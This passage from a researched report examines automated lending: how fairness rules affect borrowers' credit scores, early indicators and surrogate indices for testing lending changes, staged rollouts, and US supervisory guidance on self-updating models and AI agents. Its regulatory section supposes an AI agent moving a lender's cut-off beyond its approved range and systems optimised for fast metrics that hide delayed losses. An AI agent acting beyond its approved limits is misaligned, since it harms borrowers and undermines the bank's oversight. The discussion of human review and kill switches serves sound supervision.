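| A is 10% of applicants; a default costs 10 times the gain | Nobody approved, 0 | 40% approved, +12.0 | 30% approved, +11.3 |

In the first row, the lender wants to approve 80% of group B. Group A is small, so the lender makes more money by approving A at the same rate than by turning away good customers in B. It therefore lends to people in A with only a 40% or 55% chance of repaying, and A's average score falls. Equal opportunity avoids a decline, but A still gains less than it would under a lender that maximised profit.

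When group A is larger, losses on loans to A matter more to the lender, so it meets the rule partly by approving fewer people in B. Only the two safest bands of A get loans, and A does better than it would without the rule. In the third row, defaults are so costly that the lender would decline everyone in A without a rule. Either rule makes it lend to people who are likely to benefit.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost four times the gain on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times the gain, none of the three policies lowered their average score.

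Neither rule is always better than the other. Equal opportunity can lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. Both rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how many people in that group would repay, because it is then turning away good borrowers.

Liu and colleagues also consider a more direct approach, in which the lender maximises the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it gives up. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes this as a corrective to applying existing fairness measures after the fact. In the example's first row, the lender would approve 40% of group A. If it earned $100 on a repaid loan and lost $400 on a default, it would lose an expected $50 on each loan to the second band. This approach needs a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, and in live lending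 the evidence for that forecast would arrive as late as the defaults.

### Simulations that run for longer

Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending, but a changed score affects the borrower's next application. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates repeated lending under 768 combinations of lending policy, relative cost of a default to the bank, and number of points a borrower gains or loses. Across these combinations, the repayment probability at which a loan leaves the borrower's expected score unchanged ranges from about 44% to 83%.

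The choice between a profit-maximising and an equal-opportunity policy explained about 76% of the variation in how unfair the system became. The profit-maximising policy was fairer over time. The bank's assumed cost of default had a moderate effect, and the number of points a borrower lost by defaulting mattered much less.

She and colleagues measured how far the gap between white and Black applicants' approval rates rose above its starting level. A policy with a wide gap that never grew would score better than one whose gap started narrow and widened, even if the second policy's gap always stayed smaller. The result therefore doesn't show that Black applicants got more loans, or better results from them, under the profit-maximising policy.

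She and colleagues say that their result agrees with Liu and colleagues' work. It agrees with the theory, under which equal opportunity can cause harm, but in Liu and colleagues' credit-score simulation equal opportunity never caused a decline. She and colleagues didn't check their own simulation against real lending, and say that doing so would be very difficult and ethically questionable.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether lending to more disadvantaged applicants could eventually benefit the lender as well. Suppose a lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $500 on a default, so it breaks even when an applicant has an 83.3% chance of repaying. The lender expects to lose $8 on an applicant with an 82% chance. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 92%, and the lender would expect to earn $52 on that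 loan. If she defaults, the lender can decline her next time. Over both loans, the lender expects to earn about $35 by approving her.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, a lender that ignores fairness can end up worse off than one that gives it some weight. Their result applies to a version of fairness that tries to improve the position of the worse-off group. In simulations with American credit scores, they varied the number of points a repayment added while keeping the loss from a default at 150:

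| Points gained by repaying | Cut-off score for Black applicants without any weight on fairness | Cut-off at the smallest weight that no fairer policy beat |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | About 655 | About 620 |
| 75 | About 655 | About 580 |
| 150 | About 655 | About 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When the aim was instead to narrow the gap between the groups, the lender also became stricter with white applicants. In the simulation, the lost business outweighed the gain, and the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

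The benefit to the lender also depends on the same borrower coming back, which a competitor could prevent. Valdrighi and colleagues compare the policies by the lender's results after scores have changed, so they leave out the cost of the first round of loans. That cost is tiny for applicants just below the cut-off but could be large for those far below it.

Valdrighi and colleagues' most worrying result concerns lenders that judge a system by its accuracy. In one simulation, repayment didn't raise scores, while default lowered them by 150 points. Approving more Black applicants led to more defaults, and their later chances of repaying fell. Yet the system became more accurate, because its earlier loans had made the borrowers who defaulted worse risks with lower scores, and it then correctly declined more of them. The improvement disappeared when the researchers instead measured the lender's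 gains and losses on approved loans.

### The harm of refusing a good borrower

In Liu and colleagues' main model, being refused a loan does not lower the applicant's score. They point out that wrongful refusals can still widen the gap between groups, because people who would have repaid miss the chance to build a better record. Applying may also lower a score slightly. She and colleagues note that someone who is turned down may then apply to several other lenders, each of which checks their credit.

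Adding a cost of refusal changes the borrower's break-even point. If refusal lowers the score by r points, a loan is better for the expected score than a refusal when

225ρ − 150 > −r

If the harm from a refusal is set at 50 points, as in most of Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations, the required repayment probability falls from 66.7% to 44.4%. Fifty points is probably too much for a credit check alone, but someone who is refused may also lose a job because they can't repair a car, or may turn to a more expensive lender.

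Lenders rarely learn how refusal affects people, because they have no repayment outcomes for the applicants they decline. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, avoided this problem with a field experiment in South Africa. A lender that charged 200% a year gave loans to a randomly chosen group of marginal applicants whom its usual screening had rejected. Because the choice was random, later differences between these applicants and those who stayed rejected could be attributed to the loans.

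*Expanding Credit Access* reports that the loans brought borrowers significant net benefits across a wide range of outcomes. A summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reports mixed effects on mental health. Perceived stress rose, but symptoms of depression fell among men.

The lender also made money on the loans, though much less than on loans to more creditworthy applicants. Its cut-off had therefore been too strict, at least at that interest rate. But the profit isn't evidence that borrowers benefited, because a lender charging such a high rate can make money even if many borrowers default.

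Over the 13 to 27 months after the experiment, borrowers became more likely to have a credit score, which J-PAL says improved their chance of approval for a later loan by 19%. The loans did not change the score itself. Liu and colleagues would call this stagnation, yet the borrowers were better off in other ways. A credit score can therefore leave out much of what a loan does for someone.

The experiment involved one lender and marginal applicants, so it can't show what would happen if an automated system approved everyone. The benefits are also averages, so a minority who defaulted could have ended up much worse off even though the group gained overall.

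Other evidence on high-cost credit is less favourable. Karlan and Zinman acknowledge research suggesting that behavioural biases lead people to borrow too much. Someone who overvalues having cash today may accept a loan that leaves them worse off, in which case a high conversion rate is weak evidence that borrowers benefit. Di Maggio and Yao found that fintech borrowers took on more debt and defaulted more often, which also suggests possible harm. But they compared people who had borrowed from different kinds of lender, so their study can't show whether the fintech borrowers would have been better off with no loan.

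When Monedo approved borrowers in Spain at random, without screening them, about two-thirds fell at least three payments behind. The earlier cost estimate covered only the lender's losses. If credit scores changed by the amounts Liu and colleagues assumed, the average borrower's score would have fallen by about 74 points, although very small Spanish loans may affect credit records quite differently. A lender that approves people at random to improve its model is also experimenting on them. It can limit the harm by keeping the loans small and avoiding applicants who are very unlikely to repay.

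## How to test a lending change before its loans mature

A lender can try a new model, cut-off or price on a limited number of loans and watch how those borrowers pay over the first few months. This can expose a bad change before the lender has lent hundreds of millions of dollars under it, though it won't show what the loans will finally earn. How much the lender learns depends on how well early payments predict later losses and whether the trial separates the effect of the change from that of other events in those months.

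### What early payments can predict

The earliest sign of trouble is a missed first payment, about a month after funding. *What Lenders Need to Know About First Payment Default*, a guide from the credit bureau Experian, lists causes ranging from a sudden financial crisis to chronic overspending and deliberate fraud. A borrower's circumstances have little time to change in that first month, so a cluster of missed first payments from one broker is a good reason to look for fraud.

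Another common indicator is the share of loans at least 30 days past due three months after origination. Analysts may wait longer for mortgages. *High-Risk Defaults Could be 'Canary in the Coal Mine' for Mortgage Market* (Campbell, 2022) defines an early payment default as at least two missed payments within the first six months.

A lender can measure how well an indicator works on its own matured loans. Here is what it might find for a vintage in which 10% of borrowers eventually default:

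| Status at three months on book | Share of loans | Share that later default | Share of all defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never late | 94% | 8.5% | 80% |
| Late earlier, now caught up | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| At least 30 days past due | 2% | 60% | 12% |

In this hypothetical vintage, a borrower who is 30 days late is about seven times as likely to default as one who has never been late. But four-fifths of the defaults come from borrowers who look fine at three months, so a strong predictor of whether an individual borrower will default can still miss most of a vintage's losses.

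Lenders publish little about the strength of this link, which varies by product. Field, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, followed 845 women in Kolkata who took small business loans with payments due every two weeks. On the lender's usual contract, about 5% of borrowers missed the first payment, and half were late at some point in the first half of the schedule. But only 2% still owed money 24 weeks after the final due date. So at least half of those who missed the first payment must have repaid by then, and lateness was far too common to identify the few borrowers who didn't repay.

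*Juvenile Delinquent Mortgages* (Haughwout, Peach and Tracy, 2008) studied nonprime mortgages from 2001 to 2007 that became seriously delinquent or went into foreclosure within a year. Credit standards helped determine which loans failed early, but the economy, especially the reversal in house prices, contributed more to the rise in early defaults. A lender whose early defaults rose in 2006 therefore couldn't have concluded from this alone that its underwriting had got worse.

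Lenders also track roll rates, the share of loans that move from one stage of delinquency to the next. If 60% of loans that are 30 days late reach 60 days, and 80% of those reach 90 days, 48% of the original group default. If the two rates rise to 70% and 90%, 63% default, so the same number of late loans produces almost a third more defaults. Roll rates therefore add information to a count of late loans, but they come later and change with conditions. In a study of subprime mortgages, Danis found that both delinquency and default are sensitive to the current economy and housing market.

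Changes in reporting can also raise or lower these figures. Until October 2025, Federal Housing Administration rules counted borrowers who accepted certain kinds of help, such as a loan modification, as current from the month after the paperwork arrived. The agency then changed the rule, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group. Anyone comparing delinquency before and after that date has to allow for the change.

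### Combining early signs into a surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early indicators into one forecast of the final outcome. A researcher first uses old data to estimate how the early indicators, along with facts known at the start, relate to that outcome. She then uses this relationship to forecast the outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compares the average forecasts for the two groups.

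The hypothetical lender already has the first part in its table. Suppose it tests a new model, and at three months 92% of the new model's borrowers have never been late, 5% have caught up and 3% are at least 30 days past due. The forecast default rate is

92% × 8.5% + 5% × 20% + 3% × 60% = 10.6%

If the comparison group has the same mix as the old loans, its forecast is 10.0%. The lender would estimate that the new model adds 0.6 percentage points to lifetime defaults.

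Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of records from four sites. They set aside the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and tried to reproduce them using the other three. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimates were close to the programme's actual long-term effects. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than if they had used the long-term outcomes directly.

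The method relies on three conditions:

- The two groups in the experiment differ only by chance, apart from the change under test. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The change affects the final outcome only through the early indicators. For two similar borrowers with the same payment record at three months, it makes no difference to their later risk which model approved them. This is the surrogacy condition.
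- The old link between early indicators and final outcomes still holds for the new loans. This is the comparability condition.

The lender needs the index when it has no final outcomes from the experiment, but it can't check surrogacy without them. A looser cut-off could easily break the condition. The extra borrowers may have a 15% chance of default even if they have never been late, but the index would give them the usual 8.5%. Including each applicant's predicted risk in the index would help, as long as those predictions are accurate for the extra borrowers.

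Hidden differences between borrowers can also make a surrogate index's predictions wrong. For example, people with savings tend to pay on time both at first and later. If a lender uses reminders to increase first payments, the reminders don't give borrowers savings, so later defaults may fall by much less than the index predicts. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for dealing with such hidden differences.

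The early and late effects can even have opposite signs, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this might happen at a subscription service. A change greatly increases use among people who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those who were close to leaving, so average use and cancellations both rise.

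### When the first payment comes later

Suppose the hypothetical lender postpones every borrower's first instalment by two months. At three months on book, that instalment has only just fallen due, so nobody can be late. The index puts every borrower in the "never late" row and forecasts a default rate of 8.5%, an apparent improvement of 1.5 points, even if nobody has become more likely to repay. The comparability condition fails because "never late" in the old data meant the borrower had made several payments.

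Measuring repayment from the first due date instead of from funding may not be enough to detect later losses. In the Kolkata experiment, Field and colleagues randomly gave some borrowing groups a two-month grace period and left the others on the usual contract. Once payments began, both sets of borrowers were about equally likely to make the first payment, to make the first half of their payments on time and to repay at least half of the loan. But 24 weeks after the final due date, 9% of the borrowers with a grace period still hadn't repaid in full, compared with 2% of the others.

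Borrowers given the grace period invested more of the loan in their businesses and were more than twice as likely to start a new one. These investments were riskier and harder to turn back into cash, which could make later payments harder to meet without affecting the first few. The lender's early indicators did not show the extra defaults. Nearly three years later, these borrowers' weekly business profits were on average 41% higher than the other group's, a gain that the lender's default rate would not have measured.

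### What technology companies have learned

Online platforms have much more experience with this kind of forecasting than lenders do. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

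*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants saw more reversals with certain kinds of change, including aggressive attempts to earn more from players of online games, who then left. Loosening an approval cut-off to earn more fees seems closer to these exceptions than to a typical Netflix test.

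The participants also warned about "metric gaming". A platform might find that people who are active on day seven tend to stay, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer predicts who will stay. A lender that called borrowers just before each three-month check could make its indicator unreliable in the same way.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more and faster tests is worth the loss in reliability. But a lender can't take back a loan the way a streaming company can usually withdraw a disappointing feature.

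### Correcting the forecast as outcomes arrive

Borrowers join a trial over several months, so the first loans mature while the last ones are still young. If a trial enrols people evenly for six months and records defaults at 12 months on book, half of the outcomes are available in month 15. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares ways of using such partial results. One of them, called PPI++, starts from the real difference among matured loans and adds a correction from the forecasts:

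estimate = real difference among matured loans + λ × (forecast difference among all loans − forecast difference among matured loans)

The weight λ is small when the forecasts are poor. Suppose the default rate among matured loans is 2.0 percentage points higher under the new model, and the index predicted a difference of 0.7 points for those loans and 0.6 for all loans. With λ at 1, the estimate is 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 from the index alone.

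Chen tested both approaches on public data from marketing experiments, hiding some of the outcomes. In an email campaign with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by about 25%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time, did so only 7.2% of the time. A check for disagreement between the index and PPI++ raised a warning in just 11% of the trials. In an advertising dataset with 14 million users, the same check detected the problem. A lender with a few thousand loans is much more likely to be in the same position as the email campaign, where the check usually missed the error.

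PPI++ requires the people who joined early to be like those who joined later, which may not be true if the economy or the mix of applicants is changing. It also needs enough recorded outcomes in each group. When Chen applied it to 30,000 users and a rare outcome, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. Defaults are also rare, so a small lending trial could have the same problem.

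### How many loans a trial needs

Suppose a lender wants to notice if a change raises early default, here meaning 30 days past due at three months on book, from 2% to 3%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (its power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction. The number of loans in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives

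7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

To detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%, the lender would need about 13,800 loans per group. Even with 3,800, it has a one-in-five chance of missing a real rise to 3%, so a trial without a significant difference doesn't prove that a change is safe.

A one-point rise in the overall late rate can hide a much worse result among the extra loans. If the old model would also have approved nine out of ten of the borrowers, and 2% of those are late, the overall rate reaches 3% only if 12% of the extra borrowers are late. If the lender runs both models on every application and records both decisions, it can measure the late rate separately for the 380 or so loans that only the new model would have approved.

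The final decision should depend on profit per applicant, counting zero for anyone who didn't get a loan. Chen points out that outcomes that exist only for some participants can mislead, because the change under test affects who those participants are. In the five-group example, a lender that approved only the safest group would have a default rate of 2% and earn $17.20 per applicant, while one using the best cut-off would have a default rate of 5.7% and earn $36.20 per applicant.

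### Running the trial in stages

A lender can limit its exposure by widening a trial only as the loans age:

1. It freezes the new model, cut-off, prices and loan terms, and switches off automatic retraining in both groups. As Sigerson and colleagues note, an algorithm that learns from incoming data can change during an experiment without anyone working on it. The result would then describe a series of versions.
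2. It assigns applicants to the two versions at random. Assignment should follow the person, so that someone who resubmits a form can't end up in the other group.
3. It keeps the comparison group on the old version over the same months. Last year's loans are a poor substitute. Campbell reports that early payment defaults on Federal Housing Administration loans doubled in the year to October 2022, so a lender comparing two years could have blamed a harmless change.
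4. It caps the total amount lent under the new version. At $10,000 a loan, 3,800 loans come to $38m. The cap also limits how many borrowers the lender can harm.
5. It writes down the review dates and the results that would stop the trial before it makes the first loan.
6. It expands only when the trial loans have reached a set age with acceptable results.

Stopping rules have to allow for repeated checks. If a lender tests for a difference five times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. It can bring this back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check. After 1,000 loans in each group, early default rates of 2% and 4% would meet that standard. The lender should be quicker to stop for bad results than to declare success, since a dangerous change may also produce good early results.

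Some results need human judgement. Belfanti's *When Monitoring Should Trigger Validation* demonstrates a system for monitoring mortgage models that uses preset thresholds to separate mild "warnings" from serious "breaches". A breach leads to a review by people, who may compare the existing model with a challenger. Belfanti works for the company that sells the software, and the demonstration uses simulated data.

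Here is one possible timetable for a lender that makes 5,000 loans a month:

| Months | Applicants on the new version | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | None; the new version scores applications without affecting decisions | Sensible decisions and good results on matured loans |
| 0–3 | 25%, up to 3,800 loans | None yet |
| 3–6 | None | Early default at three months on book |
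| 6–15 | 25% | Default at 12 months on book |
| 15–27 | 50% | Default and losses at 24 months on book |
| After 27 | 95%, with 5% still on the old version | Continued comparison |

By month 15, the lender has made about $150m of loans under the new version, compared with $750m if everyone had been switched to it at once. If the change adds two percentage points to lifetime losses, the lender loses an extra $3m instead of $15m.

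### The price of waiting

This caution is expensive when the change is good. In the earlier five-group example, finding and approving the safer half of the 18% group added $58,000 in profit per 10,000 applicants. A lender that receives 10,000 applications a month and follows the timetable would lose about $700,000 in profit by month 15 and turn away about 11,300 people who would have repaid.

If the change instead approves the whole 18% group, it loses $52,000 per 10,000 applicants, and the timetable saves about $620,000. A lender that thought the two outcomes equally likely would do slightly better by releasing the change at once and checking it in month 15. But if a mistake made the system approve everyone, the lender would lose $272,000 a month, and the timetable would save nearly $3.3m. Slow expansion makes most sense for changes whose largest plausible loss is much bigger than their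 largest plausible gain, such as lending to a new type of borrower or making a big shift in the cut-off.

A lender can use shorter trials for small changes if it has already checked its index on similar changes. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library that records which early indicators matched long-term results in past studies. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' study thought that an index works only for the kind of experiment it came from, and that nobody can validate one without running at least some long experiments. Companies also tend to stop very bad changes early, so their long experiments contain little evidence about the failures it is most important to predict.

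### Making the platform share the losses

Good tests don't help much if the company running them earns its money before the results arrive. Suppose the platform in the five-group example keeps the $50 fee and sells the loans. Leaving the fee aside, the buyer earns $50 on each loan that is repaid and loses $650 on each default. As before, only loans to the three safest groups are worth making overall. The table shows the platform's expected income from a loan to the third, fourth and fifth groups under different contracts.

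| Contract | 10% default risk | 18% default risk | 30% default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on the first day | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Fee a year later, whatever happens | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Clawback: platform returns the fee after a default | $45 | $41 | $35 |
| Platform keeps 10% of every loan | $48 | $42 | $34 |
| Platform keeps 50% of every loan | $40 | $12 | −$30 |
| Repurchase: platform covers the loss on defaults within a set period, which catches half of them | $18 | −$9 | −$48 |
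| Clawback plus a $300 charge for each default | $15 | −$13 | −$55 |

Deferring the fee doesn't change which loans are profitable to the platform unless payment depends on repayment. Even a full clawback leaves the platform with an expected profit on every loan. Requiring the platform to keep 10% of each loan isn't enough either, because the fee is large compared with a tenth of the loss. Only the last two contracts remove the platform's incentive to approve the fourth group.

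A repurchase duty works here because half of the defaults happen within the repurchase period. If only a quarter did, the platform would still earn a little on the riskiest group. The duty also gives the platform a reason to delay defaults until the period has ended, for example by postponing the first payment. Retained exposure avoids that problem, but only if the platform keeps the same share of every loan, because a platform that chooses which loans to keep can sell the worst ones.

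There is little direct evidence on these contracts in automated lending. The American bank that paid its loan officers for volume kept all of its loans, but the officers still made riskier ones because their bonus score didn't include losses. The same problem can arise with a lending system if its company bears the losses but its developers leave them out of its target. Deferring pay can also reduce effort. Loan officers in India put less effort into making good decisions when the reward came later.

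All of these contracts make growth more expensive. A platform that kept half of its $50m of monthly lending would tie up $25m a month until borrowers repaid. Clawbacks and repurchases fall due together in a recession, when a platform is least able to pay, so buyers may want it to hold money in reserve. Setting the charge per default too high makes the platform too cautious. At $600 instead of $300, it would lose an average of $15 per loan to the group with a 10% default rate and would decline all 2,000 applicants, although 1,800 of them would have repaid.

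### What no early test can show

A small trial can't show how the market will respond to a full release. Brokers may not notice a looser rule until it applies to everyone instead of a quarter of applicants. Field and colleagues calculated that the Kolkata lender could break even by offering existing clients a choice between the usual contract at 17.5% interest and a grace period at 37%. The lender would no longer break even if the grace period attracted riskier new clients or if borrowers became even modestly less careful. The original experiment couldn't have shown whether the grace period would attract riskier clients, because the lender approved borrowers before they learned which contract they would get.

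A trial also cannot show how loans would perform in a recession that hasn't happened. Random assignment gives a fair comparison under the conditions of the trial. In the earlier example, looser lending raised defaults above those under careful lending by two points in a good economy and ten points in a bad one. A trial in the good economy would have measured the two-point gap correctly but would not have shown the ten-point gap.

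Older data help only if new borrowers respond to a downturn as earlier borrowers did. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, said its forecasts for Federal Housing Administration mortgages depended on this condition. Loans from the most recent four years then made up about 70% of the portfolio.

Even a model trained on a past recession can fail in the next one. Belfanti's simulated mortgage model learned from data for 2000 to 2018, including the financial crisis, that defaults rise with unemployment. When unemployment jumped in April 2020, defaults didn't follow, and the model's average prediction over the previous 12 months ended up three to four times too high. A replacement based on house prices avoided that error but underestimated defaults during the financial crisis. A lender can check whether it could survive the losses if its newest borrowers defaulted three times as often in a recession,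 but it has to choose that multiple itself.

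## How regulators treat models that keep changing

None of the main American, European Union or British rules on credit models requires a lender to hold back an update until earlier loans have matured. Regulators do want lenders to compare predictions with results and to keep monitoring models in use, but they differ in how strongly they insist on this and in how they treat models that change themselves.

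### The 2011 guidance on slow forecasts

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it.

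The agencies recognised in SR 11-7 that back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened, takes a long time when the forecast horizon is long. They told banks to use "early warning" measures from very soon after such a model's introduction and to follow the trend in its performance. For a lender, these measures would include missed first payments. Banks still had to do the full back-test later.

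The agencies also recommended testing the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side against actual outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the original. This comes close to asking a lender to wait for loan outcomes to mature, but the agencies set no waiting period, and a lender could run the comparison on old loans.

They also called for a review of each model at least once a year. That pace suits a model that staff rebuild every year or two, but a system that updates itself weekly goes through about 52 versions between annual reviews.

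### Dynamic updating as a separate risk

In March 2021 five American agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the OCC, asked for comments on how financial institutions use AI. They singled out three features that can make AI hard to manage: its results may be difficult to explain, it may use much more data than older models, and it may change itself, sometimes without human involvement. They called this last feature "dynamic updating".

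The agencies noted that changes to these models can range from small adjustments to entirely new elements. They thought the models would be especially hard to validate when a recession or financial crisis made new data unlike the training data. They also asked how an institution can tell whether a model is working as intended when the same input produces different outputs over time.

This question is hard to answer in lending. If the predicted risk for applicants with the same record falls from 15% in March to 12% in June, borrowers may have become safer, or the system may have counted too many recent loans as good. It will take months for the June borrowers' results to show which explanation is right. A request for comments creates no duties, and the guidance that replaced SR 11-7 five years later doesn't treat dynamic updating as a separate subject.

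### What changed in April 2026

All three agencies issued the replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve reference SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Recommended | Recommended |
| Monitoring a model in use | Recommended | Recommended |
| Long forecast horizons | Early-warning measures, then a full back-test | No specific advice |
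| Adjusted models | Test old and new versions against outcomes | Timing of validation varies with how often and how much a model changes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Such guidance isn't legally binding, and the agencies now say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of model risk leads it to break the law or adopt what they call unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that lost heavily on a badly monitored credit model could therefore face action over the losses, but not just for skipping the recommended tests.

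The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. If one of these smaller banks lends through a platform such as Upstart, the section on outside suppliers would apply. That section covers understanding how a supplier's model works, monitoring it and comparing its predictions with outcomes, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

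The guidance describes outcomes analysis as a check on a model's performance against its objectives and business use. This is a weakness for systems tuned on fast metrics, because if a lender's stated objective is a higher conversion rate, a model could pass the check within a week. The check helps detect delayed losses only if the lender has made repayment part of the objective.

The guidance also treats recalibration mainly as something a bank considers after monitoring reveals a problem. But a self-updating system may recalibrate dozens of times before anyone can monitor the outcome of the first change.

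At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. It had already told small community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year.

### A score that updates itself and an agent that moves the cut-off

The 2026 guidance applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It excludes simple calculations and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lending system can include both covered and excluded parts.

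| Part of the system | Does SR 26-2 apply? |
|---|---|
| A statistical risk score that retrains itself | Yes |
| A fixed cut-off that staff chose without a model | Probably not to the cut-off alone |
| Software that moves the cut-off by a set formula | Depends on whether statistical or economic theory underlies the formula |
| An AI agent that decides when to move the cut-off | No |

The guidance can treat two changes differently even when they have the same effect. Suppose a lender declines anyone with a predicted risk above 14.3%. If its score recalibrates itself and multiplies every prediction by 0.9, the lender will start approving people whom the old score rated at up to 15.9%. An AI agent could approve the same people by leaving the score alone and raising the cut-off to 15.9%. The guidance covers the first change but not the agent that makes the second.

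The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance excludes, such as an agent. They also recommend looking at how models interact, which should lead a careful bank to test the score and the agent together. They planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Binding American law also sets few rules on the timing of updates. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lets a lender use an applicant's age in a credit score only if the lender builds the scoring system on data from applicants in a reasonably recent period, revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary to keep it predictive. Even for these systems, the regulation sets no minimum wait between adjustments.

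### What the OCC tells its examiners about AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" here means what the American government used to call artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary software. The change of name follows an executive order from earlier that autumn.

The framework lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the OCC refers to the April guidance for other models. The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, and that technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.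 By the same reasoning, a few lines of code that can move a lender's cut-off may deserve more attention than a complex model that only suggests a change.

Examiners can sort AI uses into four illustrative tiers. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is one tier lower. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the tiers, including reversibility. A lender can easily reverse an agent's new cut-off but not the loans it has already led to, so a lender that considered only the cut-off would underestimate the risk.

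The OCC suggests that a bank may reassess a system and document its purpose again after a "material" change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the amount and frequency of checking may depend on how fast a system changes and whether it relies on continuously updated models. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour later changes.

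A bank still has to decide what counts as material, which is difficult when a system makes many small changes. According to a passage that another law firm, Mayer Brown, quotes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank lets an agent set the cut-off between 13% and 15%. If the agent moves it to 16%, the bank can stop it that day without waiting to see whether the new borrowers default. But this limit doesn't help if the agent stays within the range while the underlying score becomes less accurate.

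Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring can cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, with measures and thresholds that reflect a system's autonomy and rate of change. The bank still chooses the measures, but a sensible set for a lender would include both this week's approvals and the default rates of matured vintages.

The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before the system carries it out, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can step in. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a reviewer may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review.

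Late outcomes make it especially hard for reviewers to get the information they need. A manager who approves a new cut-off every Monday may have the authority to refuse and plenty of time to think, but for the last few months of changes she can see only approvals, conversions and some early payments. If she relies on these, she will probably approve the same changes that a system optimised for fast metrics would have made by itself.

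The framework also mentions circuit breakers and kill switches, which can stop an agent quickly. They may prevent most of the damage a payment agent would do, but they can't undo the loans a lending agent has already made.

The framework doesn't require banks to do any of this. The Mayer Brown lawyers note that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC set no new expectations or enforceable standards, and it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Existing laws still apply, including the duty to tell declined applicants why they were declined, so a lender whose system changes weekly needs to record which version it used for each decision. Lenders without a national bank charter generally have other supervisors, and state regulators published their own AI framework for examiners in September 2026, according to Steptoe.

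### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

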